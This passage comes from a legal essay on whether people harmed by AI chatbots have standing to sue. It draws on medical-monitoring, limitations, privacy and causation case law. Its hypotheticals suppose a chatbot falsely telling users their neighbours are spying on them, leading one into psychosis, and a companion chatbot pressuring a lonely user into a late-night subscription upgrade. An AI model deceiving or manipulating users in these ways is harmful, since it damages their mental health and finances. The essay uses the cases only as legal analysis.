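California's highest court instead based its test on probability. In *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1993), four people had drunk well water contaminated by toxic waste from a nearby landfill. The court held that healthy people can generally recover for a negligently caused fear of cancer only if reliable medical opinion says they will more likely than not develop it. Buckley's 5% would have been far too low. The court relaxed this requirement for defendants who act with malice, oppression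 or fraud, so internal documents showing that a company knowingly exposed people to danger could change the result.

*Buckley* and *Ayers* interpreted a statute about railroads and did not discuss Article III. The Court decided Buckley's claims without questioning his standing, but a decision that does not consider standing cannot settle whether the plaintiff had it, as Sykes pointed out in *Pierre* about an earlier debt-collection ruling.

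### Medical monitoring

Some states let healthy people recover the cost of tests under a claim called medical monitoring. The usual justification comes from a 1984 decision of the D.C. Circuit. In the court's example, Smith rides a motorbike through a red light and knocks Jones down. Jones lands on his head, and doctors recommend expensive tests for internal injuries, which find nothing. The court reasoned that Smith should still pay for the tests because his carelessness made them necessary.

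The actual case arose from the 1975 crash of a plane carrying Vietnamese orphans out of Saigon. The survivors' representatives said that the crash and the loss of cabin pressure might have damaged the children's brains, and the court upheld an order requiring Lockheed, the plane's manufacturer, to pay for diagnostic examinations. Medical monitoring has therefore extended beyond cancer to conditions that affect thinking and behavior, although those children had been through a violent physical event.

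West Virginia's highest court adopted this reasoning in 1999 and set out six requirements. The plaintiff must prove significant exposure, compared with the general population, to a proven hazardous substance through the defendant's wrongful conduct. The exposure must have increased the plaintiff's risk of a serious latent disease, meaning one that develops unnoticed. That increase must make it reasonably necessary to have regular tests different from those a doctor would otherwise prescribe, and the tests must be able to detect the disease early. Other states refuse such claims. In 2013 New York's highest court rejected a claim by long-term smokers without disease who wanted the cigarette maker Philip Morris to pay for lung scans.

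The West Virginia claim reached the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025). Lee Ann Sommerville sued over a plant in South Charleston that had released ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. She had no illness, and the trial judge dismissed the suit because *TransUnion* does not allow damages for risk alone.

The appeals court reversed by two votes to one. Judge DeAndrea Benjamin wrote that the trial judge had misdescribed the injury. In her view, Sommerville was suing over the exposure itself and the need to pay for tests now, not over the chance of cancer. Benjamin called this injury "a present physical one" and considered it at least as concrete as the injury to the 1,853 people about whom TransUnion had sent false terrorist alerts to businesses.

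Chief Judge Diaz, who had written *Beck*, dissented. He thought medical monitoring was no different from the credit monitoring in that case, because people pay for both to watch for something that may never happen. There was no evidence about who in Sommerville's proposed class would develop cancer, if anyone would. Benjamin had distinguished *Beck* because the harm there depended on what an unknown thief would do next. Diaz replied that the thief was not the only reason the patients had lost.

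Diaz is right that a need for tests comes from a risk, since nobody would order them if there were no chance of cancer. Benjamin's stronger point is that the gas had already entered Sommerville's body, and that West Virginia requires medical proof that she needs tests now. It is much less clear that the exposure would be an injury without the tests, and Diaz did not read the majority as holding that it would.

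Sommerville's case also shows how much evidence an exposure claim may need. Her expert used a computer model to estimate emissions from 1984 to 2019, filling gaps in the records with assumptions. The trial judge had excluded his testimony as unreliable, but the appeals court ruled that the companies should challenge his data before a jury. Diaz complained that the expert had not explained why his estimate of exposure half a mile from the plant was 100 times higher for 1984 than for other years.

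The Fourth Circuit refused to rehear the case in November 2025, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Fourth circuit denies rehearing in case with major implications* reports that the case will resume before the trial judge. The U.S. Supreme Court denied review on May 26, 2026, according to its docket for *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville* (2026). A denial does not mean that the justices agreed with the decision. Mealey's *High Court Refuses To Hear Challenge To Expert Ruling* (2026) describes the companies' petition as a challenge to the ruling on expert evidence, so it would be unwise to infer the justices' views on standing from the denial.

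### Facebook's content moderators

The best-known attempt to seek medical monitoring for people exposed to disturbing material is *Scola v. Facebook*, filed in a California state court in September 2018. Selena Scola had worked for a staffing company for about nine months, removing prohibited posts from Facebook. Moderators saw images and videos of child sexual abuse, torture, murder and suicide. Scola developed post-traumatic stress disorder. According to her complaint, touching a computer mouse or walking into a cold building could set off her symptoms.

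She claimed that Facebook had failed to protect moderators and had ignored safety standards it helped write. The suit also covered other moderators, many of whom had no diagnosis. It asked Facebook to pay for a fund that would screen them for psychological injury and treat those who needed it. This closely resembles Buckley's request for checkups, except that the moderators were exposed to violent images rather than asbestos.

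In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million, without admitting wrongdoing, in a settlement covering more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, which they could spend on screening. Those with a qualifying diagnosis could get more for treatment and apply for up to $50,000 in damages. Facebook also promised moderators access to counseling and changes to their software, such as muting videos by default. Split evenly among 10,000 people, $52 million would be $5,200 each before legal fees, so very few could have received the maximum.

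A settlement is a contract between the parties. The judge who approves a class settlement decides whether it is fair to the class, not whether the defendant broke the law. Facebook may have paid because it expected to lose, or because a trial would have been expensive and embarrassing. No court ruled that viewing violent images is an injury, or that healthy moderators were entitled to screening. Because the case was in state court, the plaintiffs did not have to meet Article III's standing requirement. The settlement does show that screening people for psychological harm is practical when a company can identify who did the work.

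Moderators also differ from most chatbot users. Their job required them to view this material for hours a day, which is far more exposure than receiving one disturbing reply. Their risk of post-traumatic stress was well known before Scola sued.

### Three users of the same chatbot

Suppose a chatbot tells Leah, Carl and Joan over several weeks that their neighbors are spying on them. Leah comes to believe it, and a psychiatrist diagnoses her with a psychotic disorder. She spends two weeks in hospital and loses her job. Carl is frightened and sleeps badly for two months, but he never sees a doctor. Joan finds the messages ridiculous and deletes the app.

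Leah has the best claim to standing. Her medical bills and lost wages are financial losses, which count as injury in every federal court, so she may never have to argue that distress is enough. She still has to prove that the chatbot caused her illness, and some states might reject a negligence claim because she suffered no physical injury. If she wins, she could cite *Ayers* to seek compensation for her fear of another episode. That would extend the decision, which involved asbestosis, a physical disease.

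Carl's standing depends heavily on where he sues. The Fifth Circuit might accept his fear as an injury, and the Eleventh might too if he also spent time dealing with the problem. The Seventh would probably reject it, although he could point out that Sykes limited her statement about worry to debt-collection cases. Records of his insomnia would help him almost anywhere. Even with standing, he would still have to satisfy the tort rules on distress, and he was not at immediate risk of physical harm unless the messages led him toward a dangerous confrontation.

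Suppose Joan has seen harmful chatbot output but has suffered no other effect. *Debtor Loses Appeal in Suit Over Single Collection Letter* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports an Eighth Circuit ruling that merely receiving one unlawful letter is not a concrete injury. Receiving an unwelcome chatbot message seems no different.

She could try to claim the cost of psychiatric screening, as Scola did for the moderators. Her exposure would be easier to prove than Sommerville's, which had to be estimated from wind patterns over a chemical plant, because the developer's records would show every message. The other requirements would be much harder to meet. Text on a screen is not obviously a "hazardous substance," and no study has measured how much such messages raise a healthy person's risk of psychosis. The tests must also differ from what a doctor would prescribe without the exposure. An expert panel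 that advises the US government on preventive care already recommends that all adults be screened for depression, so a claim for that test would probably fail.

In the Fourth Circuit, Joan would also have to choose between two precedents. Benjamin treated Sommerville's injury as physical because she had breathed the gas. Two months later, Richardson applied *Beck* to stolen data. He suggested that *Beck* might cover only data breaches and similar injuries, citing Sommerville's physical injury, but left the question open. A conversation resembles stolen data more than inhaled gas, so a judge there would probably apply *Beck*, the stricter rule.

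### When the harm appears years later

Every state sets a deadline for suing, called a statute of limitations. California, for example, generally allows two years for personal injuries. If the period always began with the defendant's conduct, people with slow-developing diseases would often run out of time before they became ill. Courts and legislatures have addressed this with the discovery rule, which starts the period when the plaintiff learns, or reasonably should have learned, of the injury and its likely cause.

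The Supreme Court applied this approach to a railroad worker in *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Tom Urie had breathed silica dust on steam locomotives for about thirty years before silicosis, a lung disease, stopped him from working. The railroad argued that he had sued too late because he must have contracted the disease long before. The Court held that the period for suing began only when the accumulated effects of the dust appeared.

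The period for filing a lawsuit can start before a plaintiff knows that anyone was careless. In *United States v. Kubrick* (1979), a veteran lost some of his hearing after a government hospital treated his leg with an antibiotic. A doctor told him in 1969 that the drug had probably caused the loss, but he did not learn until 1971 that using it might have been negligent. The Court held that his two-year filing period had begun in 1969. A chatbot user whose psychiatrist blames the chatbot should likewise not wait for evidence of what the developer did wrong. Many states pause the period for children and for people whose mental illness prevents them from managing their affairs, which could protect some of the most seriously affected users.

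Claims for exposure complicate these rules. If exposure is already an injury, as Benjamin held in *Sommerville*, a company can argue that the limitations period began when the plaintiff learned of the exposure. Courts also usually require people to bring all their claims from one wrong together, so an early suit for medical testing might prevent a later suit over cancer. Many courts have made an exception for separate diseases. In *Wilson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corp.* (1982), the D.C. Circuit let a widow sue over her husband's mesothelioma even though doctors had diagnosed his asbestosis more than six years earlier. It is less clear how a court would treat anxiety that later becomes psychosis, because a developer could argue that this is a single illness getting worse.

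The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act gives victims one year to sue, and in *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019) the Supreme Court held that the year generally starts with the violation, whether or not the victim knows about it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which Ramirez sued TransUnion, allows two years from discovery but no more than five from the violation. A new statute on chatbots could follow either model, and both would make it hard for users with delayed harms to sue in time.

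Many states also have statutes of repose, which set a final deadline for suing that runs from something the defendant did, such as selling a product. In *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014), landowners in North Carolina learned in 2009 that chemicals from an old electronics plant had contaminated their well water. The company had sold the site in 1987, and the state's deadline was ten years. The Supreme Court held that a federal law extending the time for pollution victims to sue did not override the state's deadline, so the landowners' time to sue had run out before they learned of the contamination.

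These cutoffs weaken the argument in *TransUnion* that a victim can wait and sue if the risk comes true. Suppose a doctor finds kidney damage eleven years after Owen took the pills. A discovery rule would still let Owen sue, but a ten-year cutoff that began when the chatbot answered him would bar the suit. During those ten years, a federal court would not have awarded him damages for the risk alone.

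## Which privacy harms count when nothing tangible is lost?

An invasion of privacy, such as a landlord listening at a tenant's wall, often causes no financial loss or illness, but American courts have let victims sue for decades. In *TransUnion*, the U.S. Supreme Court gave two such wrongs, intrusion upon seclusion and disclosure of private information, as examples of intangible harms that count. Federal judges have since compared these two wrongs with many newer complaints, about everything from text messages to website tracking. Their rulings are a good guide to how a judge would treat a claim over a manipulative chatbot that did no measurable damage.

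### The two privacy torts

Both torts grew out of an 1890 article in which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by instant photography and newspaper gossip, argued for a "right to be let alone." In 1960 the law professor William Prosser sorted the cases that followed into four torts. The other two concern using a person's name or likeness and publicity that creates a false impression. Elliot (2022) argues in *There's No Understanding Standing for Privacy* that Prosser's categories stopped the law from developing, so courts struggle with violations that fit none of them.

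A person commits intrusion upon seclusion by deliberately intruding on somebody's solitude or private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) gives the example of someone who rents a room next door and photographs a neighbor's bedroom through a telescopic lens for two weeks. Opening someone's private mail or hounding them with phone calls also counts. The victim does not have to show that anyone else learned anything, because the harm is being watched or disturbed.

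The tort of public disclosure of private facts protects people from humiliation. The defendant must publicize something about a person's private life, such as a photograph of a woman nursing her child, that is highly offensive to reveal and of no legitimate public concern.

Appeals courts disagree about how closely a modern harm must match one of these torts. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, considered a claim against a debt collector that had sent a man's details to the company that printed its letters. The court looked for each essential element of public disclosure and found no publicity. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, asks only whether the kind of harm is similar. In 2024 it rejected an almost identical claim anyway, because telling a mailing company about a debt does not humiliate the debtor in public. The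 two approaches often produce the same result, but the Third Circuit's would more readily accept a harm that no existing tort quite describes.

### One text message and a face scan

GoDaddy agreed to settle a class action over unwanted marketing calls and texts. About 7% of the class had received only one text. In 2019, the Eleventh Circuit had held that a single text was too trivial to be an injury, comparing it to having a flyer waved in one's face. In the GoDaddy case, *Drazen v. Pinto* (2023), the full court unanimously reversed that position and held that a single unwanted text can be an injury.

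Few people would call one marketing text highly offensive, so the recipient would probably lose an ordinary suit for intrusion. But the judges treated offensiveness as a matter of degree. They reasoned that a text disturbs a person's peace in the same way as a nuisance phone call, though less severely, and that Congress, which had passed a law against such messages, could let people sue over the lesser harm. Amy Coney Barrett had reasoned similarly in 2020, as an appeals judge, in a case about a man who received five texts. A year later she joined the majority in *TransUnion*.

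The Ninth Circuit considered a different kind of intrusion in *Patel v. Facebook* (2019). Facebook's software analyzed users' uploaded photographs, made a mathematical template of each face and suggested who was in the picture. Illinois requires companies to obtain consent before collecting this sort of data, and a group of Illinois users said Facebook had not done so. They did not claim to have lost money. The court held that making the templates without consent invaded their private affairs. It was concerned that a template could be used, for example, to identify a person in other photographs or in surveillance footage. Facebook later settled for $650 million.

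*Patel*'s discussion of what Facebook might do with the templates looks weaker after *TransUnion*. But the ruling does not depend entirely on future misuse. A face template can identify a particular person as soon as the company makes it, and people cannot change their faces as they can a password.

### Watching people shop

Session-replay software records what visitors do on a website, including their mouse movements, clicks and typing, so the company can replay the visit like a video. In August 2025, two appeals courts decided that this recording was not in itself an injury. Both cases involved Microsoft's Clarity program, and both plaintiffs sued under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law and for intrusion upon seclusion.

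Amber Cook looked at products on the website of GameStop, a video game retailer, typed in some searches and put an item in her cart. She never entered her name, address or payment details. In *Amber Cook v. GameStop Inc* (2025), Judge Fisher held for the Third Circuit that she had suffered nothing like the harm of either privacy tort. The software had captured nothing embarrassing, and GameStop had shared what it captured only with Microsoft.

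In *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), session-replay software had recorded Ashley Popa as she browsed for pet supplies. The software sorted its recordings into more than 30 categories, but it seems to have masked her street number and zip code. Judge Jed Rakoff, writing for the Ninth Circuit, observed that Microsoft had at most learned her pet-store preferences and the name of her street. He compared the recording to a store clerk watching which aisles attract customers. No Ninth Circuit judge voted to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Won't Face Privacy Suit Over 'Session Replay,' Court Confirms*.

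A single text can be an injury even though a millisecond-by-millisecond recording of someone's behavior is not. Fisher explained that a person can intrude either by disturbing someone's solitude or by prying into something private. An unsolicited call disturbs the recipient's solitude, so its content does not matter. Cook noticed no interruption, so she had to show that GameStop had pried into something private. This distinction makes sense, but it favors companies that watch people without their knowledge.

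Cook and Popa also argued that Pennsylvania's legislature had settled the question by making the interception illegal. The judges replied that a legislature can let people sue over an existing harm but cannot create the harm by passing a law. In *Drazen*, Congress had lowered the amount of disturbance a person needed to suffer to sue, whereas the Third and Ninth Circuits thought Cook and Popa had suffered no disturbance of the relevant kind.

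A broken privacy promise can change whether a court lets people sue. The Third Circuit had earlier allowed suits over tracking on Nickelodeon's children's website and over Google's bypassing of privacy settings in web browsers. Nickelodeon had told parents, "We don't collect ANY personal information about your kids." Fisher distinguished both cases because GameStop had made no such promise. A chatbot company that assures users their conversations are private and then shares them would be in a worse legal position than GameStop.

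Judge Freeman clarified the line between browsing and private information in *In re BPS Direct* (2026), a Third Circuit case about the outdoor retailers Bass Pro Shops and Cabela's. Eight customers sued over session-replay software. Six had only browsed, and they lost for the same reason as Cook. The other two had made purchases, and the court inferred that the software had captured their complete card numbers. Freeman held that this resembled searching someone's wallet. The two buyers therefore had standing based on intrusion, but they could not rely on public disclosure because the software companies had shown the numbers only to the retailers.

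Freeman also rejected an argument based on the software companies' ability to combine a person's visits to different websites and attach a name to them. She called this "a theoretical path to injury, not an actual one," because the customers had not alleged that any company had done so on these websites.

Judges still disagree about what is private. *Third Circuit Holds That Unauthorized Collection Of Credit Card Information* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2026) cites two federal trial judges in California who found no invasion of privacy in the capture of card numbers. In 2025 the D.C. Circuit held that a woman had standing to sue a news publisher whose website had disclosed to Meta, Facebook's parent company, which videos she watched. The court reasoned that what people choose to watch can reveal sensitive things about them, though she lost the case on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit may decide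 whether collecting a website visitor's internet address is an injury in a case that was pending in June 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Drummer v. CoStar Group, Inc* (2026).

Popa's second case was about shopping for pet stairs on the website of Harriet Carter Gifts. A trial judge had ruled for the company without a trial. In March 2026 the Third Circuit held that Popa lacked standing because she had not claimed that anyone collected sensitive information about her. Bloomberg Law's *Harriet Carter Gifts Beats Wiretapping Suit Over Web Tracking* (2026) reported that this also cancelled the company's victory, and the case went back to a state court.

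### When the recording is of a conversation

People tell chatbots much more than Popa revealed by browsing a pet store's website. Rakoff left room for claims about sensitive medical or financial information, and many chatbot conversations contain both. If a user proved that an outsider secretly read those conversations, the user's injury would resemble intrusion upon seclusion much more closely than Popa's did.

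No federal appeals court seems to have decided whether recording a chatbot conversation is an injury. The closest ruling is the Ninth Circuit's *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), about messages a customer sent through a chat feature on the shoe company's website. The court decided the case on the requirements of California's wiretapping law rather than on standing. The customer needed evidence that Salesforce, which supplied the software, had read her messages or tried to, but her evidence showed at best that it could read them.

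In January 2026, a trial judge in Chicago found an injury in a case about phone calls to dental clinics. RingCentral's AI listened to the calls, transcribed them and analyzed the callers' moods, allegedly without their knowledge. According to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026), the judge gave the caller who sued standing because secret listening closely resembles intrusion. She then lost because the federal Wiretap Act exempts interceptions that a communications provider makes in the ordinary course of its business, and AI analysis was part of what RingCentral sold.

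In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a California trial judge let callers sue over AI software that transcribed their calls to other companies. The judge held that they had a claim under state law because Google was capable of using the calls to train its models, whether or not it did. In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello warns that *Popa* could defeat such claims in federal court, because the capability to cause harm is not itself a harm. Aiello accepts, however, that judges might preserve *Ambriz* by treating phone calls differently from website tracking. In July 2026, another California judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, about AI features in Gmail, partly because the users had not identified any personal information that the AI had accessed. The callers in *Ambriz* still have a good argument for being allowed to sue, because Google's software did transcribe their conversations, and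 the transcription itself could be the injury. Google's ability to use the calls afterwards would then matter only in deciding whether it broke the law.

Users have begun to bring similar claims over ChatGPT. A class action filed in May alleges that tracking code on OpenAI's website sent people's questions to Meta and Google (PPC Land, *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google*, 2026). In a separate suit, two users object to outside contractors reading conversations (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). OpenAI's main defense in August was consent. It argued that it informs users in its terms that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026).

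These suits concern who saw the conversation, so they would do little about what the chatbot said. A user could win even if the chatbot's advice was excellent, and could lose after being deceived by it because nobody else saw the conversation.

### Is the test too narrow?

Privacy law professors Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove think courts overlook many real harms. Their paper *Privacy Harms* (2022) sorts the harms caused by misuse of information into physical, economic, reputational and psychological harm, discrimination, damage to relationships and loss of autonomy. They count manipulation as a loss of autonomy, along with coercion, broken expectations and people's reluctance to speak or act freely when they think someone is watching. They also argue that a law meant to deter companies should not always require proof of harm, because that requirement makes more sense when the purpose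 is to compensate a victim.

*Standing and Privacy Harms* (Solove and Citron, 2021) applies this approach to *TransUnion* and calls the error in the 6,332 unsent credit files a "data quality harm." A sensible person whose file contains a false terrorist alert may put off applying for a job or a loan until the company corrects it, and by then the job may have gone to someone else. This can happen even if nobody outside the company sees the file. The argument works well for people who know about the alert, but less well for most of the 6,332, because nobody proved that they had opened the letters about it.

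They also call the Court's approach a "horseshoe test," in which being close is enough but nobody knows how close. The first court to consider Warren and Brandeis's idea rejected it, and the two privacy torts became widely accepted only in the middle of the twentieth century. If a harm can become "traditional" within a few decades, it is hard to see why a legislature may not recognize a new one. I think this is their best criticism, because the Court cannot easily treat history as the limit while accepting history this recent.

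Another of their arguments is less convincing. They point out that intrusion upon seclusion does not require anyone to spread information, and ask why the Court required TransUnion's customers to show that someone had. But those customers were complaining about a false statement in a file, which resembles defamation much more than prying.

Solove and Citron also defend private lawsuits as a way to enforce the law, because regulators do not have enough staff to pursue every violation. When Congress wrote the Fair Credit Reporting Act, it severely limited people's right to sue under state privacy and defamation law, and let them sue under the Act in exchange. In their view, the Court took away the right to sue under the Act but left the limits on state claims in place.

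The *TransUnion* majority had replied to this sort of argument by saying that enforcing the law for the public is the executive branch's job. Business groups also object to the size of the potential damages. California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 for each violation without proof of loss, so a website that recorded one visit from each of 200,000 Californians could in theory owe $1 billion. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-friendly legal group that supported Microsoft in *Popa*, warns that many ordinary websites could face claims for millions or tens of millions of dollars. Companies may settle such cases even when they would probably win, because losing would ruin them.

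That is a good reason to worry about large fixed awards for trivial violations, but less of a reason to call the violations harmless, since a legislature could lower the award or cap the total. The separation-of-powers argument is stronger, but it depends on knowing who is uninjured, which is the point in dispute. Calling Cook uninjured is plausible because GameStop didn't know who she was. It would be much less plausible to say the same of someone whose therapist-like chatbot had passed every conversation to an advertiser.

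### Looking for a match for harmful conversation

Joan's chatbot told her that her neighbors were spying on her, but she never believed it. A court following *TransUnion* would ask her to name a traditional harm that resembles hers, and five are plausible.

The most obvious is deceit, also called fraudulent misrepresentation. The victim must have justifiably relied on a deliberate lie and lost something as a result. Joan did not believe the chatbot, so she neither relied on what it said nor suffered a loss. In *Trichell v. Midland Credit Management* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit dismissed two men's suits over debt-collection letters for much the same reason. The men called the letters misleading but did not claim to have been misled. The U.S. Supreme Court later quoted that decision with approval in *TransUnion*.

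Negligent misrepresentation covers careless statements as well as lies, so it better describes most bad chatbot answers. One version compensates people for financial losses and another for physical injuries, but both require the victim to have acted on the information. Ruth acted on the chatbot's answer by taking the two medicines, and she ended up in hospital. Owen relied on the same answer but suffered no physical harm, and reliance alone would not be enough for him. Even an injured person can lose on the law. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to two people who needed liver transplants after relying on the guide to decide what was safe to eat.

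Undue influence is the legal doctrine closest to manipulation because it covers pressure that overcomes a person's own judgment, even without a false statement. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a superintendent and a principal went to a California schoolteacher's apartment and persuaded him to resign at once. Police had arrested and questioned him, and he had not slept for about 40 hours. An appeals court let him try to cancel the resignation. It listed signs of excessive persuasion, including an unusual time and place, insistence on an immediate decision and the absence of outside advisers. A companion chatbot that urges a lonely user to upgrade a subscription at two in the morning might show several of these signs.

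Courts use undue influence mainly to cancel contracts, gifts and wills. If the user bought the upgrade, they lost money and hardly need an analogue. If the chatbot changed only their opinion of a neighbor or a tax policy, there is no transaction to cancel. A user could argue that the underlying harm is the loss of free choice, and that Congress could let people sue over a small loss, as it did with unwanted texts. That argument might help someone the chatbot had influenced, but not Joan, who made up her own mind throughout.

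Defamation doesn't require anyone to act on the statement. The 1,853 people in *TransUnion* whose alerts reached businesses had standing without proving that each business had believed the alert or refused them credit. Defamation protects a person's reputation with others. The chatbot falsely accused Joan's neighbors in its conversation with her, so their claim is closer to defamation than hers, even though they never used the chatbot and may not know what it wrote. False statements to Joan about herself would not have affected her reputation, because nobody else would have seen them.

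The remaining privacy harm is intrusion upon seclusion. Joan opened the app and started the conversations, so the chatbot did not interrupt her the way a telemarketer does. If the app had kept sending messages after she told it to stop, *Drazen* suggests that even one could be an injury, whether or not she believed it. But the injury would be the interruption, so a friendly message about the weather would cause it too. A lawyer could try to argue that manipulation intrudes on a person's private thoughts, but the *Restatement*'s examples involve watching, searching and pestering people, and none involves persuading them.

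A user who never believed the chatbot may find a better precedent in housing law. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black woman, asked Havens Realty about apartments to test whether the company discriminated. An employee falsely told her that none were available. She did not intend to rent one and may have expected the lie. The U.S. Supreme Court still let her sue, because Congress had given everyone a right to truthful information about available housing, regardless of race.

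*Havens*, which the Court has not overruled, could support a statute giving chatbot users a right to truthful answers about, say, their medicines. But it would be a risky basis for a suit today. *TransUnion* requires people who were denied information to show that they suffered bad consequences as a result. A judge could also distinguish Coleman's case by saying that her real injury was racial discrimination, since Joan suffered nothing comparable.

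## Who can sue over a harm spread thinly across many people?

A chatbot with millions of users could raise the number of psychotic episodes in a state, or move a whole electorate slightly toward one candidate. The people harmed might not know that the chatbot had affected them. A plaintiff has to show that they are one of those people to sue in federal court. To win damages, they also have to prove that the chatbot caused their own injury, which is usually harder.

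### Complaints that everyone shares

A "generalized grievance" is a complaint that the plaintiff shares equally with the rest of the public, such as an objection that the government is breaking the law. Federal courts will not hear it. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the case about the abortion drug mifepristone, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) explained the rule with a question from an article by Justice Scalia: "What's it to you?" A person whose only answer is a moral or political objection has to take it to Congress or the executive branch.

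The doctors in that case said that they might have to complete abortions against their consciences. Kavanaugh agreed that this would injure them, but federal law already lets doctors refuse. The doctors also argued that they would have to treat more emergency patients. Kavanaugh rejected this argument because it would also let an emergency-room doctor challenge a rise in the speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour. For the same reason, a psychiatrist who sees more delusional patients because of chatbots would lose if she sued the government for failing to regulate chatbots.

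The medical associations said they had spent money studying mifepristone and petitioning the government about it, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing." A charity that pays for safety tests of a chatbot is in the same position. The Court contrasted the associations with HOME, the housing group in *Havens*, because Havens Realty's false information had interfered with HOME's counseling service for people looking for homes. A crisis line whose volunteers got wrong answers from a chatbot they used at work would have a similar claim.

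An injury can still count when nearly everyone shares it. In *Federal Election Com'n v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters believed that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organization, had spent enough on federal elections to qualify as a "political committee," which would have to disclose its donors and spending. The election commission disagreed, and the voters sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that they had standing, even though any other voter could have made the same complaint. Justice Breyer explained that the cases rejecting widely shared harms had all involved abstract ones, such as a general interest in seeing the law obeyed, whereas these voters lacked particular information that would help them judge candidates. Like Alito later in *Spokeo*, he cited mass torts as injuries that many people share and can still sue over.

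Scalia's dissent relied on a 1974 case, *United States v. Richardson*, in which a man sued to make the government publish the CIA's spending and lost. He had said he needed the figures to vote intelligently. Breyer distinguished the case partly because it had focused on the man's rights as a taxpayer. Scalia called this "a silly distinction," and he seems to be right, since the man had also sued as a voter. Breyer's better argument was that Congress had passed a disclosure law to protect voters, whereas the man in *Richardson* relied on a general clause of the Constitution.

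*Akins* would be a useful model for a law requiring developers to publish reports of serious chatbot incidents. If a developer withheld the reports, users could all suffer the same injury, though after *TransUnion* each would need to explain what difference the information would have made. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child could do that easily. *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022) argues that the public should be able to challenge developers' assessments of their own systems in court. It points out that when police use a face-recognition system trained on racially biased data, the fault affects a whole group, but the law offers a remedy only to someone like Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested.

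*Akins* is less useful for challenging political persuasion. Breyer said that interference with many people's voting rights could be an injury, but a chatbot that argues for a candidate does not stop anyone from voting.

### A state's lost coastline

The most generous ruling on a diffuse harm is *Massachusetts v. EPA*, in which several states and others challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. An appeals judge had reasoned that global warming harmed "humanity at large" and so injured nobody in particular. The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) disagreed, five to four. Massachusetts owned much of its own coastline, and its experts said that warming had raised global sea levels by 10 to 20 centimeters during the twentieth century. The state was already losing land, and the Court counted that loss as an injury even though every other coastal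 state was losing land too.

The agency also argued that American cars contributed too little to the problem for a court to get involved. Justice Stevens answered that governments rarely solve large problems all at once, and that if small steps could never be challenged, most regulation would escape review. The Court found it enough that the agency's refusal contributed to the state's injury.

A private user would have trouble relying on this decision. Stevens gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state, and a state cannot protect its territory by negotiating an emissions treaty with China or India. Congress had also created a right to challenge the agency's refusal. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, accused the majority of inventing a new doctrine for states. The Court has since been less willing to let states sue. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two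 states could not challenge the federal government's priorities for immigration arrests, although they said the policy cost them money.

The climate comparison also fails on causation. Every ton of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so every source contributes a little to every lost acre. But a chatbot may cause one user's psychotic episode and have nothing to do with another user's.

### Which 30 of the 130?

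Courts in toxic-exposure cases distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a certain kind of harm, from specific causation, which means that it caused the plaintiff's harm.

Suppose that 100 people in a large group would have a psychotic episode in a given year without a chatbot, and that 130 do once the group starts using one. A good enough study could prove general causation by showing that the chatbot produced 30 extra cases, but it could not identify which 30. If nothing else distinguishes the 130 people, each has a 30 in 130 chance, about 23%, of being ill because of the chatbot. A plaintiff in a civil case normally has to prove that their claim is more than 50% likely to be true, so all 130 would lose, including the 30 whom the chatbot harmed.

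Some courts have turned this arithmetic into a rule. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1995), families blamed a morning-sickness drug, Bendectin, for their children's limb defects. The Ninth Circuit required them to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Under that rule, the chatbot would have to raise the number of cases above 200.

Evidence about a particular person can change the 23% figure. Suppose that 90 of the 100 ordinary cases occur in people with a history of psychosis and 10 in people without one, and that the chatbot adds 15 cases to each group. A person with no history who becomes ill then has a 15 in 25 chance, or 60%, of being ill because of the chatbot, and could win. For a person with a history, the chance is 15 in 105, or about 14%. A history of psychosis helps a user seeking an injunction, because it raises the risk of a future episode, but it may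 hurt the same user in a suit for damages, because it offers another explanation for a past episode.

A transcript is also better evidence than most toxic-exposure plaintiffs have. Leah, whose chatbot told her that her neighbors were spying on her, could use the transcript to show that she expressed no such belief until the chatbot suggested it. Asbestos fibers leave no comparable record of how a disease began. But if Leah had raised the subject herself, the developer would say that she was already becoming ill.

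The figure of 30 may also be too low. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued that extra cases are a poor measure of how many people an exposure harmed, because the exposure may also have made other people ill sooner. If the chatbot made 40 of the 100 ordinary episodes happen several months sooner, it affected 70 of the 130 people, or 54%.

All these calculations require a measured effect, and none is yet available for psychosis. Metcalf and colleagues warn that companies have a reason to remain ignorant of the harm their systems do, because they can be liable for failing to act on dangers they knew about.

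### Paying everyone a share

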